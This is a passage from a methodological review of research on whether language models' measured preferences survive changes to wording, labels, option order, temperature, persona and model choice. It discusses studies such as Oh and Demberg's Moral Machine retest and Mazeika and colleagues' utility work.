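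In a second study, Cummins re-examined a widely cited 2023 result from Argyle and colleagues, who had used GPT-3 to predict each of 11 survey answers from a voter's other answers. They compared how strongly each pair of answers was associated among real and simulated voters, and the two sets of associations had a correlation of 0.72. Cummins tried 66 alternatives, combining four other models at several settings with three prompt layouts and two amounts of background information. Only 53 produced a usable result, because some models refused to guess a person's age, gender or race. Across these, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

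The highest figure, 0.84, must come from a specification with complete answers for fewer than 100 of the 500 voters, because the range among specifications with at least 100 was 0.23 to 0.78. When Cummins left out age, gender and race, all 66 specifications were usable, and the range was wider, from 0.01 to 0.86.

The original sample also had a smaller average error (0.05) than any of the 53 alternatives (0.08 to 0.19). Argyle and colleagues therefore reported an unusually favourable specification, whether or not they looked for one. The comparison isn't exact, because they used about 2,400 voters and none of the alternatives used GPT-3.

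### The nearest work on preferences

No published study appears to have run a full cross on a model's own preferences. The closest ones vary several choices but cross few of them, or cross them and then pool the results. Mahajan and colleagues, for example, asked each model about every ordered pair of 16 values in five templates, for a total of 240 × 5 = 1,200 questions. They combined the templates to reduce the influence of any one phrasing, so their rankings don't measure how much the phrasing mattered. Analysing each template separately would give five specifications without new questions. Trhlik and colleagues crossed deployment context with temperature for one model, and found significant differences between contexts in 22 of 60 tests at a temperature of 1 and in 25 to 31 at lower temperatures.

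Oh and Demberg (2025) show in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that a preference finding can be badly wrong when researchers test too few variations. They re-tested results from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one group or another. Takemoto had earlier reported that most language models, like most people, would rather save humans than pets and larger groups than smaller ones.

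Oh and Demberg repeated the original test on Llama 2 7B with 50,000 dilemmas and got almost identical results. They then changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and nearly every preference reversed. With letters, the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer.

Models that habitually chose one label appeared to have moral preferences because the original dilemmas were unbalanced. In dilemmas between humans and pets, choosing Case 1 spared the pets in 6,278 dilemmas and the humans in 2,039, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would save the pets 75% of the time and appear to prefer them. Oh and Demberg rebuilt the dilemmas so that each kind of victim was equally likely to appear in either position, then tested eight models. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, chose Case 2 in 99% and 96% of dilemmas and had almost no preference on many of the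 characteristics. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B showed clearer preferences, but many of these differed from the ones Takemoto had reported.

They also combined each of eight versions of the prompt with both kinds of label and gave the resulting 16 prompts to four open models. Each figure below is the share of Llama 3.1 70B's answers that differ from its answers to the original prompt, which used the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2".

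| Change to the prompt | Labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" | Labels "(A)" and "(B)" |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 19.8% |
| Labels swapped, so that the second label comes first | 36.7% | 52.4% |
| Dilemma options swapped | 19.3% | 26.1% |
| Double bars between sections | 10.9% | 19.3% |
| Triple hash signs between sections | 11.4% | 20.1% |
| Last instruction phrased as a question | 11.3% | 19.8% |
| "Better for you" instead of "better for autonomous driving" | 13.9% | 25.3% |
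| Instruction never to begin with "I" | 11.7% | 20.3% |

Oh and Demberg compare these figures with 0%, the rate they would expect from a robust model. But they used a temperature of 0.6, so some answers would probably have changed even with an identical prompt. Four different edits in the first column of figures each changed between 10.9% and 11.7% of answers, which suggests that this noise floor may have been about 11%. In the second column, the same four edits changed about as many answers as the letters did alone. If the noise floor was about 11%, punctuation had little effect of its own, while the labels and their order had a large one. The most damaging edit prints "(B)" before "(A)", which few researchers would do, so it arguably doesn't belong in a set of defensible specifications.

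Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 prompts in 12.6% of dilemmas, compared with 0% to 1.3% for the three smaller models. These percentages are low partly because agreement across 16 prompts is a strict test. If the 70B model's changes had been spread randomly across dilemmas, it would have given the same answer every time in only about 2% of them. The changes must have been concentrated in some dilemmas, while the model's choice was firm in others. Its most consistent preferences were for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets, the two that are hardest to dispute.

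Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. They ruled out the simpler explanation that the models couldn't follow the instructions, since the models did well when one option killed people and the other killed nobody. But indifference could also explain the results, because a model with no view on whether to save a fit person or an unfit one would also change its answer when the labels changed. None of the models is more recent than 2024, so the results are better evidence of how such tests fail than of how current models choose.

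Task preferences show a similar pattern in newer models. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve options, including writing a poem, engineering a lethal virus and doing nothing, under five question templates. They replied either in free text or in a structured format that forced a choice. Each task ranked on the same side of "do nothing" in both formats, but the strength of the preference often changed considerably. Part of the difference arose because both models frequently refused to choose between two harmful tasks in free text, which left less data for ranking those tasks against each other.

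Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, varied the type of question instead of its wording. They gave the same 5,144 situations, ranging from everyday dilemmas to conflicts over AI policy, to 35 model configurations, each a model with a fixed prompt layout and software. Each model rated prepared responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them with each pair shown in both orders, and wrote its own response without seeing any options.

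In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. A different response won all eight of its paired comparisons, and the model's own written answer focused on legal options, safety and regaining control. A researcher who used only one of these methods would have reached a different conclusion about what the model values depending on which one they chose.

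All 17 configurations in the study with enough usable data tended to choose the response they had rated higher, with a median rate of about 73%, counting ties as half. Only ten met all the conditions that Chetvergov and colleagues had set for reporting the effect, such as that it hold up when any one of the four collections of situations was left out. The other 18 configurations lacked enough usable data. Fifteen of the 35 were base models, which developers have not trained to follow instructions, and they often failed to answer in the required form.

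Chetvergov and colleagues found that models' ratings matched their free answers less closely than they matched their choices. They scored each type of evidence on ten broad values, such as security and achievement. The ordering of the ten values had a median correlation of 0.73 between ratings and choices, but only 0.43 between ratings and free answers. Some of that drop may come from the rule used to parse the free answers. When they scored the same free answers with five automatic methods, two of them agreed with a third on the leading value in only 31% and 32% of cases.

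Option position affected the choices of all 18 configurations eligible for that test. Ten leaned towards option A and eight towards option B, with the strongest leans 16 percentage points towards A and 11 towards B. Each configuration made thousands of paired choices, so even a lean of a few points would be statistically significant. The unanimous result therefore shows that some position bias is very common, but not that it is usually large. Position bias was small compared with the models' preference for their own answers. When Chetvergov and colleagues had each model choose between its own earlier answer and the prepared ones, all 17 eligible configurations preferred their own, with a median score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. The score counted only choices that stayed the same when the order was reversed. The models may have stable preferences that their own answers express, or an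 answer written for the situation may be better than a prepared one.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues also studied preferences, but those of imaginary customers. In their main experiment, a model read a description of a traveller and a departure airport, then wrote out the probability that the traveller would choose each of 300 American airports. The researchers compared the resulting distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. Divergences between different sizes of Llama, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, were 0.36 to 0.50. Changes to the prompt, including changes to the traveller's circumstances and the season, produced divergences of 0.13 to 0.33. Any two sizes of Llama gave the same top five destinations in fewer than 13% of cases. The differences between sizes were smaller in the Qwen and Mistral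 families.

### Which choices matter most, and why the studies disagree

| Study | What the result measures | Choice with the largest effect | Choices with smaller effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crainic and colleagues | Gap between simulated partisans | Framing on gun control, model on the other two questions | The other four choices |
| Cummins | Accuracy of simulated people | Information about the person, on four of five measures | Grouping of the questions |
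| Oh and Demberg | Choices in life-and-death dilemmas | Labels and their order | Separators and punctuation |
| Huang, Diggans and colleagues | Destinations of simulated travellers | Model | Prompt changes |
| Trhlik and colleagues | Preferences between countries | Deployment context | Temperature, paraphrase |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Blame in personal quarrels | Format of the answer | Surface edits to the post |

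Some of the disagreement comes from how different the options were. Switching from a model with 8 billion parameters to one with 405 billion is likely to have a larger effect than switching between two similar models, and changing a comparison into a vlog script alters a prompt more than replacing a word with a synonym. Model choice will almost inevitably have the largest effect in a study that includes widely different models but only gentle rewordings. The rankings in the table therefore reflect the options each researcher chose as much as the behavior of language models.

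The choice of model belongs in the multiverse when the claim is about language models in general, because a researcher could reasonably have used any of several models. If the claim is that one particular model prefers x to y, results from other models are about a different subject. Huang, Diggans and colleagues found that the model mattered more than the wording, but this doesn't mean that wording can be ignored when studying a single model, because a shift of 0.13 to 0.33 could still change the conclusion about that model.

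The results also differ partly because the studies count different things. Oh and Demberg counted individual answers that changed, while Trhlik and colleagues' temperature test compared whole rankings, in which many changes cancel out. Suppose a model picks x in 600 of 1,000 questions, and a new wording turns 60 of those answers into y and 60 of the others into x. The wording has changed 12% of the answers, but the model still picks x 60% of the time, so both kinds of result can be correct for the same model. The overall share is more useful for learning which option the model tends to favour, but the share of answers that change matters more to someone who relies on a single answer.

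The type of question also matters. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used five versions of the prompt for each of several tests of values and measured how much the scores varied, as a percentage of their average. Scores varied by 9.3% on a questionnaire about the model's own values and by 2.5% on decisions in concrete scenarios. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because they depend on the average score in each test, but a gap that large suggests that wording affects how models describe themselves more than what they decide.

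Oh and Demberg found high flip rates with dilemmas that were also concrete, but they counted single answers from older models, many of which picked an option by its label rather than its outcome. Their dilemmas also often set one weak consideration against another. When the dilemma depended on the number of lives, even Llama 3.1 70B's choices were relatively stable. How much instability a study finds therefore depends heavily on how many close calls it includes.

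The effect of answer labels can also depend on how a model was trained. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* found that the effect of training on a model's values was visible under all five prompt templates, but a template with lettered answers gave different scores. It attributes this difference to the use of numbered answers in training. If so, the effect of labels would vary between models according to the formats their developers had used, and researchers could not apply an estimate from one model to another.

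The studies seem to disagree most about the effect of temperature. Changing it hardly affected the ranking of countries in Trhlik and colleagues' test but moved Cummins's correlation from 0.24 to −0.18. Chance may explain part of that change, and the rest probably comes from what each study measured. Temperature mostly determines how much a model's replies vary, which has little effect on a ranking averaged over many replies. A correlation between two scales, however, depends entirely on how the replies vary from one simulated person to the next.

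## What stability across specifications shows about a preference

When Oh and Demberg relabelled the options, nearly all of Llama 2 7B's apparent moral preferences reversed. It is tempting to conclude that the model never had any. The argument behind that conclusion runs as follows:

1. A preference holds when only irrelevant details change.
2. The specifications differ only in irrelevant details.
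3. The result changes from one specification to another.
4. So the model has no preference.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. For Llama 2 7B they probably are, since the label on an option doesn't affect who should survive. In many other studies, at least one premise is doubtful.

### Where the argument can fail

Requiring a preference to survive every irrelevant change is too strict even for people. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tests when models choose a premium product. The average model was more than twice as likely to do so when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practical use, and people's choices shift in the same direction. Some of these shifts are reasonable, since someone may want better chocolate for a treat than for baking. Others are harder to defend, such as the 36% rise in the models' rate of premium choices when payment came from a gift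 card instead of a checking account. The source of the money has no bearing on the product, yet similar changes substantially affect people too.

Irrelevant changes to a question can also alter a shopper's choices, and one explanation is that people partly build their preferences when asked. Few would say that such a shopper has no preferences. It is more realistic to assume that a preference survives most irrelevant changes, and that a stronger one survives more of them. Instability then suggests a weak preference, and only extreme instability suggests none at all. Instability should still count for more against a model than against a shopper, because a shopper also pays for things, returns them and complains, whereas a model's answers are often the only evidence of its preferences.

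The premise that specifications differ only in irrelevant details is false when they ask different questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had five models compare cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist and collectivist versions of the same letter. The prompt gave the model the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The researchers expected the role to make no difference, but it changed the ratings significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. This shift is weak evidence against a stable preference, because an applicant might reasonably like a letter that stresses personal achievement while a manager wants a team player.

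The result can also appear to change when the model's behaviour hasn't. Suppose a model picks x over y 55% of the time under every specification, and the researcher collects 40 independent replies for each. Sampling noise alone will make y win in about 21% of specifications and tie in another 10%. In a multiverse of 20 specifications, about four would show the opposite preference. With 400 replies per specification, only about 2% would.

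A researcher can check for this by comparing the spread of the results with the spread that noise would produce. In this example, the standard error of each result is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 40), or 7.9 percentage points. If the 20 results have a standard deviation of about 8 points, noise accounts for the spread. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the part that noise doesn't explain is √(20² − 7.9²), or about 18 points.

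Weak preferences also reverse under real but trivial influences. Suppose an odd phrase adds 0.3 to the utility of x in Thurstone's model, with every variance at one half. A model that picked x 45% of the time will now pick it 57% of the time, which counts as a reversal. A model that picked x 5% of the time will now pick it 9% of the time, which does not. The phrase has the same effect on utility in both cases, so a count of reversals mostly measures how many near-even choices the study contained.

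Even when all the premises hold, the conclusion applies only to the options compared. Llama 3.1 70B changed many of its answers across Oh and Demberg's 16 prompts, but its preference for saving more lives was fairly consistent.

### Coherent values or an artefact of the question

Mazeika and colleagues make the best-known case that large models have stable values. Besides finding that cycles become rare as models grow, they fitted utilities to some of each model's choices and used them to predict the others. The predictions became more accurate with scale. They then repeated the procedure on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with several kinds of superficial change:

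- six translations
- typing errors and altered punctuation
- differently phrased questions
- other labels, such as "Red" and "Blue"
- long software engineering logs before the question

Within each kind of change, the versions produced strongly correlated utilities. If the utilities were artefacts of the prompt, they should have changed when the prompt did.

The models' free-form answers provide similar evidence. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and compared each answer with the model's measured utilities. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

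These robustness checks cover only two models from one company. They also change one kind of detail at a time, so they can't reveal interactions between details. Their list of outcomes includes extremes, such as a devastating asteroid impact, that keep the correlations high even if the finer rankings change.

Mazeika and colleagues also interpret one common kind of instability, in which a model always picks the same letter, as indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. A model that ignored the content of the options would not change its answers with the sum. They add that utilities fit better when a fixed letter counts as a tie, but this is weaker evidence, because averaging over both orders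 would improve the fit even if the letter habit were a meaningless bias.

Khan and colleagues argue that measured cultural alignment, meaning how closely a model's answers match those of a particular culture, depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions. They asked their five models 180 international survey questions and changed only the presentation, by reversing the answer scale or having the model reply with the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey.

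The typical distance between countries is an easy benchmark to exceed. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, and a country's figure averages over many people, so countries differ much less than individuals do. But it is the right benchmark for a study claiming that a model thinks more like Japan than like Brazil. If printing the scale in reverse order shifts the model's answers by more than that distance, the claim has little support.

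Khan and colleagues then retested a finding from Mazeika and colleagues, that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. They had GPT-4o compare 11 countries in pairs. It rated some countries above others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but answered "No preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. They conclude that such answers are largely constructed in response to the format of the question.

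The two results are compatible. Suppose the difference in utility between two countries averages 0.25 and varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model states a preference only when the difference is greater than 3 in either direction. It would then favour one country in 60% of forced choices and answer "no preference" 99.6% of the time. A neutral answer can therefore hide a slight lean that a forced choice would make look like a considered value. Some of the unevenness on the four-point scale may also be due to chance, since each country's score is based on only 60 ratings.

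Exchange rates can exaggerate a slight lean further. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They derive such rates by fitting a curve for each country,

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b,$$

where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power (difference in b) / a. With an invented slope of 0.1, a rate of ten to one requires a difference of only 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23. Under the earlier assumption about variances, that corresponds to choosing one country over the other 59% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. A shocking rate can therefore come from a weak lean if the model isn't very sensitive to numbers.

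Which result matters depends on the claim. Someone who plans to let a model allocate scarce aid needs to know what it does when it has to choose, but anyone who claims that the model believes American lives are worth less has to explain why that preference never appears in its answers when it can decline to choose. Khan and colleagues write that their work doesn't show that evaluations of cultural alignment are fundamentally invalid.

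### Preferences that depend on the context

Both sides treat a preference as belonging to the model as a whole, but it could instead belong to the model in a particular context. Trhlik and colleagues interpret their own results this way, having found that preferences shifted with the writing task.

A persona can change preferences much more. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two tasks to complete, with and without a persona prompt. The utilities of an "evil" persona correlated at −0.15 with those of the default assistant. A researcher who pooled the two sets of choices could find little preference for anything, even if each persona chose consistently.

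If a model's preferences depend on context, a preference that reverses across specifications may show only that the researcher left out a variable. But a researcher can always invent a context to explain a reversal, so this explanation is convincing when someone names the context beforehand and uses it to predict choices that haven't been collected yet. A persona or a kind of writing task could pass that test and would matter to users. Changing the labels from "Case 1" to "(A)" might also have a predictable effect, but nobody would treat the label format as part of a model's preference for saving pedestrians.

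### Changing the options by degree

Most robustness checks vary the question around fixed options, but Ajayi and colleagues kept the question fixed and gradually improved one option. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer A+, a better version of A, to B. If it prefers B to A+, its preferences form a cycle.

One of their seven-step "ladders" starts with a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes, reaches ordinary happiness in the middle, and ends with the most intense happiness of that person's life. Before using a ladder, they checked that another model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the order of its steps. When 15 of their 16 model configurations compared two steps of the same ladder, the configurations chose the better step 97.3% of the time on average.

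Models were less consistent when they compared a ladder option with something outside the ladder. In one example from Ajayi and colleagues, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between each level of a person's happiness and saving one alligator from death. At two steps up in happiness, the model became less likely to choose the person's happiness. Across all ladders, fixed alternatives and models, only 59.5% of cases had no step where the chance of choosing the ladder option fell. This share ranged from 10.1% for a base model to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

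The test can be too lenient or too strict. A model that picks the alligator at every step passes because its flat curve never falls. Opus 4.6 had flat curves, and only 58% of its comparisons showed a statistically significant trend along the ladder, the lowest share of any model. Its top score may therefore partly reflect insensitivity to the steps. The base model's score of 10.1% is probably too low, because it was calculated from probabilities, which differ slightly at every step, so a tiny dip was enough to fail. That score is still far above chance, since seven different values in random order would pass only once in 5,040 times.

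For most of the other models, a failure is more serious than a tiny dip in win rate. At temperature zero, a model that answers without reasoning has a win rate close to 0%, 50% or 100% at each step, so a fall means that its answer changed in at least one order of the options. A drop from 100% to 50% is hard to justify when the option has just improved, though it isn't a full cycle because the two options are only tied.

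Ajayi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 80% of the comparisons and found that, for 95.1% of ladders, a statement's position on its ladder helped predict the remaining comparisons, so the answers were far from random. Most language models therefore respond to how good an option is without ranking every option consistently. This is a weaker kind of coherence than Mazeika and colleagues describe, and Ajayi and colleagues also dispute that coherence grows with scale. In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did better than the largest, both with and without reasoning.

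With reasoning, models passed 89% of comparisons about life and species but only 39% about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this gap arises because models reproduce real disagreements in their training data. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin, with only four ladders about life and species and three about freedom.

### One ordering or several

Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model both treat inconsistent choices as noise around one ordering. This implies strong stochastic transitivity, which can be tested. If a language model picks x over y 60% of the time and y over z 70% of the time, it should pick x over z at least 70% of the time. Independent noise can weaken a preference, but it can't produce systematic violations of this rule.

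*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests the rule on seven open-weight models and four sets of 50 items. The models judged which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should sacrifice, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers used four wordings of the questions, showed the options in both orders and labelled them at random. In nearly all cases, the violations were larger than any single ordering with independent noise could explain, and they remained when the wording and order were fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

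A model that switches between several consistent orderings can produce such a cycle. Suppose that each time it answers, it follows one of three orderings with equal probability: A above B above C, B above C above A, or C above A above B. It will then pick A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. These majority choices form a cycle, although none of the orderings contains one. The same thing can happen when groups of people vote.

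The researchers fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, each with its own weight, and tested it by predicting choices on pairs of items left out of the fitting. In most cases the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on sacrifices and half-lives. Human choices about sacrifice also split between orderings. One that protects the vulnerable accounted for 59% of them, and one that protects people of high status for 26%. Gemma 4 31B had only one ordering on the sacrifice task, and it resembled the more common human one.

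A model that produces several orderings does not necessarily hold several values. Models also produced several orderings when comparing city populations, where there is a right answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in one ordering and 41st in another, which looks like confusion about Denver. The number of orderings is also uncertain. On sacrifices, the same model had an effective count of 4.89, close to the permitted maximum of five, and the method became less reliable in simulations with five orderings. The researchers also acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could look like extra orderings.

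If a model does follow several orderings, an average can be misleading. A model that strongly prefers x in half its replies and y in the other half will score 50%, just like an indifferent model. A researcher could try to tell the two apart by asking several related questions in one conversation. If the model follows a mixture of orderings, its answers within a conversation might be consistent with each other, though earlier answers would probably influence later ones in an indifferent model too.

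### When every specification agrees

If a preference appears under every wording, order and temperature, those choices didn't create it. But it could still come from something all the specifications share, such as the forced choice, the text that describes the options, or a trained tendency to give the answer that sounds best.

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, looked for reproducible choices in cases with no right answer. They arranged 200 random numbers below 1,000 into 200 pairs and asked five models which number they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders and under 50 wordings. The models favoured the larger number in 70% to 79% of cases. For comparison, three randomly generated rankings of the numbers placed the larger one higher in 41% to 55% of cases.

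This choice is regular and reproducible, but it is unclear what the model would gain from a larger number. The model may have learned that "more" usually goes with "better". Blumer and colleagues also found that small wording changes could trigger or remove some regularities, often for no obvious reason. An average over 50 wordings can therefore look solid even when only some of them produce the regularity.

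Crow Tech's *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, a May 2026 audit, tested 42 models on 30 pairs of ordinary words, with questions as bare as "sweet or bitter?", and collected 48,316 usable answers. Averaged over both orders, the models picked whichever word came first 67.5% of the time in the bare prompts. They still strongly favored some words once the orders were balanced, choosing "sweet" over "bitter" 90.7% of the time and "smooth" over "rough" 88.3% of the time. They chose "triangle" and "oval" equally often.

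A multiverse that varied only order and sampling would record a strong, stable preference for "sweet", although nobody had said what was sweet or what the choice was for. Adding one sentence about coffee without milk before the question raised the share for "bitter" from 10.1% to 99.8%. The models seem to have picked the word that best fitted the text. Differences in word frequency accounted for only about 5.5% of the variation between pairs. Crow Tech makes no claim about inner preferences.

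The audit shows that a model's stable answers can come from the words used to describe the options. It doesn't show that they always do, since a person who answered "sweet" might well be reporting a taste. To test this, a researcher can vary the descriptions of the options as well as the question, for example by describing two desserts through their ingredients instead of as "sweet" and "bitter". A choice that follows the dessert is better evidence of a preference than one that follows the adjective. Many multiverses leave this test out, because they reword the question but keep the same option texts in every specification.

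Training can also produce a stable answer. If developers have trained a model to say that all lives matter equally, it may say so under every wording while its forced choices favor some lives over others. The stable answer is then good evidence of what the model will say, but weaker evidence of what it will do.

### Evidence from outside the multiverse

A preference normally affects what someone does to get the preferred thing, as well as how they answer questions about their preferences. Chetvergov and colleagues found that models' ratings matched their free answers less closely than their forced choices, which is one reason to look beyond the questionnaire.

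*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether measured utilities affect how well models work. The seven models had coherent utilities, which predicted 94.4% of choices not used to fit them. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. They told the model that a sponsor would fund an outcome if its piece won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Other models compared the pieces without seeing the promise.

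Pieces written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of comparisons (interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so promising a preferred outcome had no detectable effect. The models could do better work, since pieces written after a plea for extra effort won 76.8% of the time. They also responded to some outcomes. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor.

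The researchers conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that an outcome motivates a model. That is fair for this kind of effort, but a translator who prefers one charity to another may translate equally well for both, and in three of the four subject areas even the low-ranked outcomes saved lives. A more direct test would make the model give something up for the outcome, such as accepting a longer task or a smaller budget.

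A model's moves in a game have consequences within that game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences from its answers to questions and uses them to predict its moves in the final round of each game, when there is no later round to plan for. The answers only partly predicted the moves. The predictions differed from the moves most consistently in how much money the model earned for itself. How much they differed for the partner's earnings and the environment depended on the game and the model.

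Gilg and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a task's utility from a weighted sum of the model's internal activations as it processed that task alone. On unseen tasks, the predictions correlated with measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. Because the model saw no alternative task, option labels and order can't explain this result.

They then added the probe's direction to Gemma-3-27B's activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from the activations for the other. The model chose the first task between about 1% and 99% of the time, depending on the strength and sign of the change. A random direction had no effect, which suggests that the probe's direction helps cause the choice. Harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones along this direction for the default assistant, but harmful tasks scored higher for the evil persona, which fits the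 view that preferences depend on context.

The probe was trained on forced choices, so it may share some of their faults. It also separated true statements from false ones, so it may track something broader than preference, such as whether a reply is appropriate. Even so, an internal quantity that predicts new choices and changes them when a researcher alters it is much stronger evidence of a preference than consistent results across another fifty wordings.

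### What each pattern of results permits

The table uses invented results for the choice between poems and code. It assumes that the specifications share an estimand and that the researcher has collected enough replies to measure the noise.

| Pattern across specifications | Share choosing poems | Claim it permits | What to check before claiming more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 63% to 68% everywhere | When it has to choose, the model picks poems about two times in three under the versions tested | Whether the choice survives new descriptions of the tasks, a neutral option and a cost |
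| Shifted in size | 55% to 85%, always above half | The model leans towards poems, by an amount that depends on how someone asks; report the range and avoid a single exchange rate | Which choice moves the size, and whether it changes the estimand |
| Reversed by one choice | About 70% under one wording, 35% under the other | Two separate claims, one for each wording; no general claim about poems and code | Whether the wordings really ask the same question; if they do, the preference is weak or depends on the wording |
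| Scattered, with no choice accounting for it | 30% to 70% | The study found no consistent direction; this doesn't prove indifference | Whether noise explains the spread, whether a better poem or an easier bug moves the answer, and whether several orderings predict new choices better than one |
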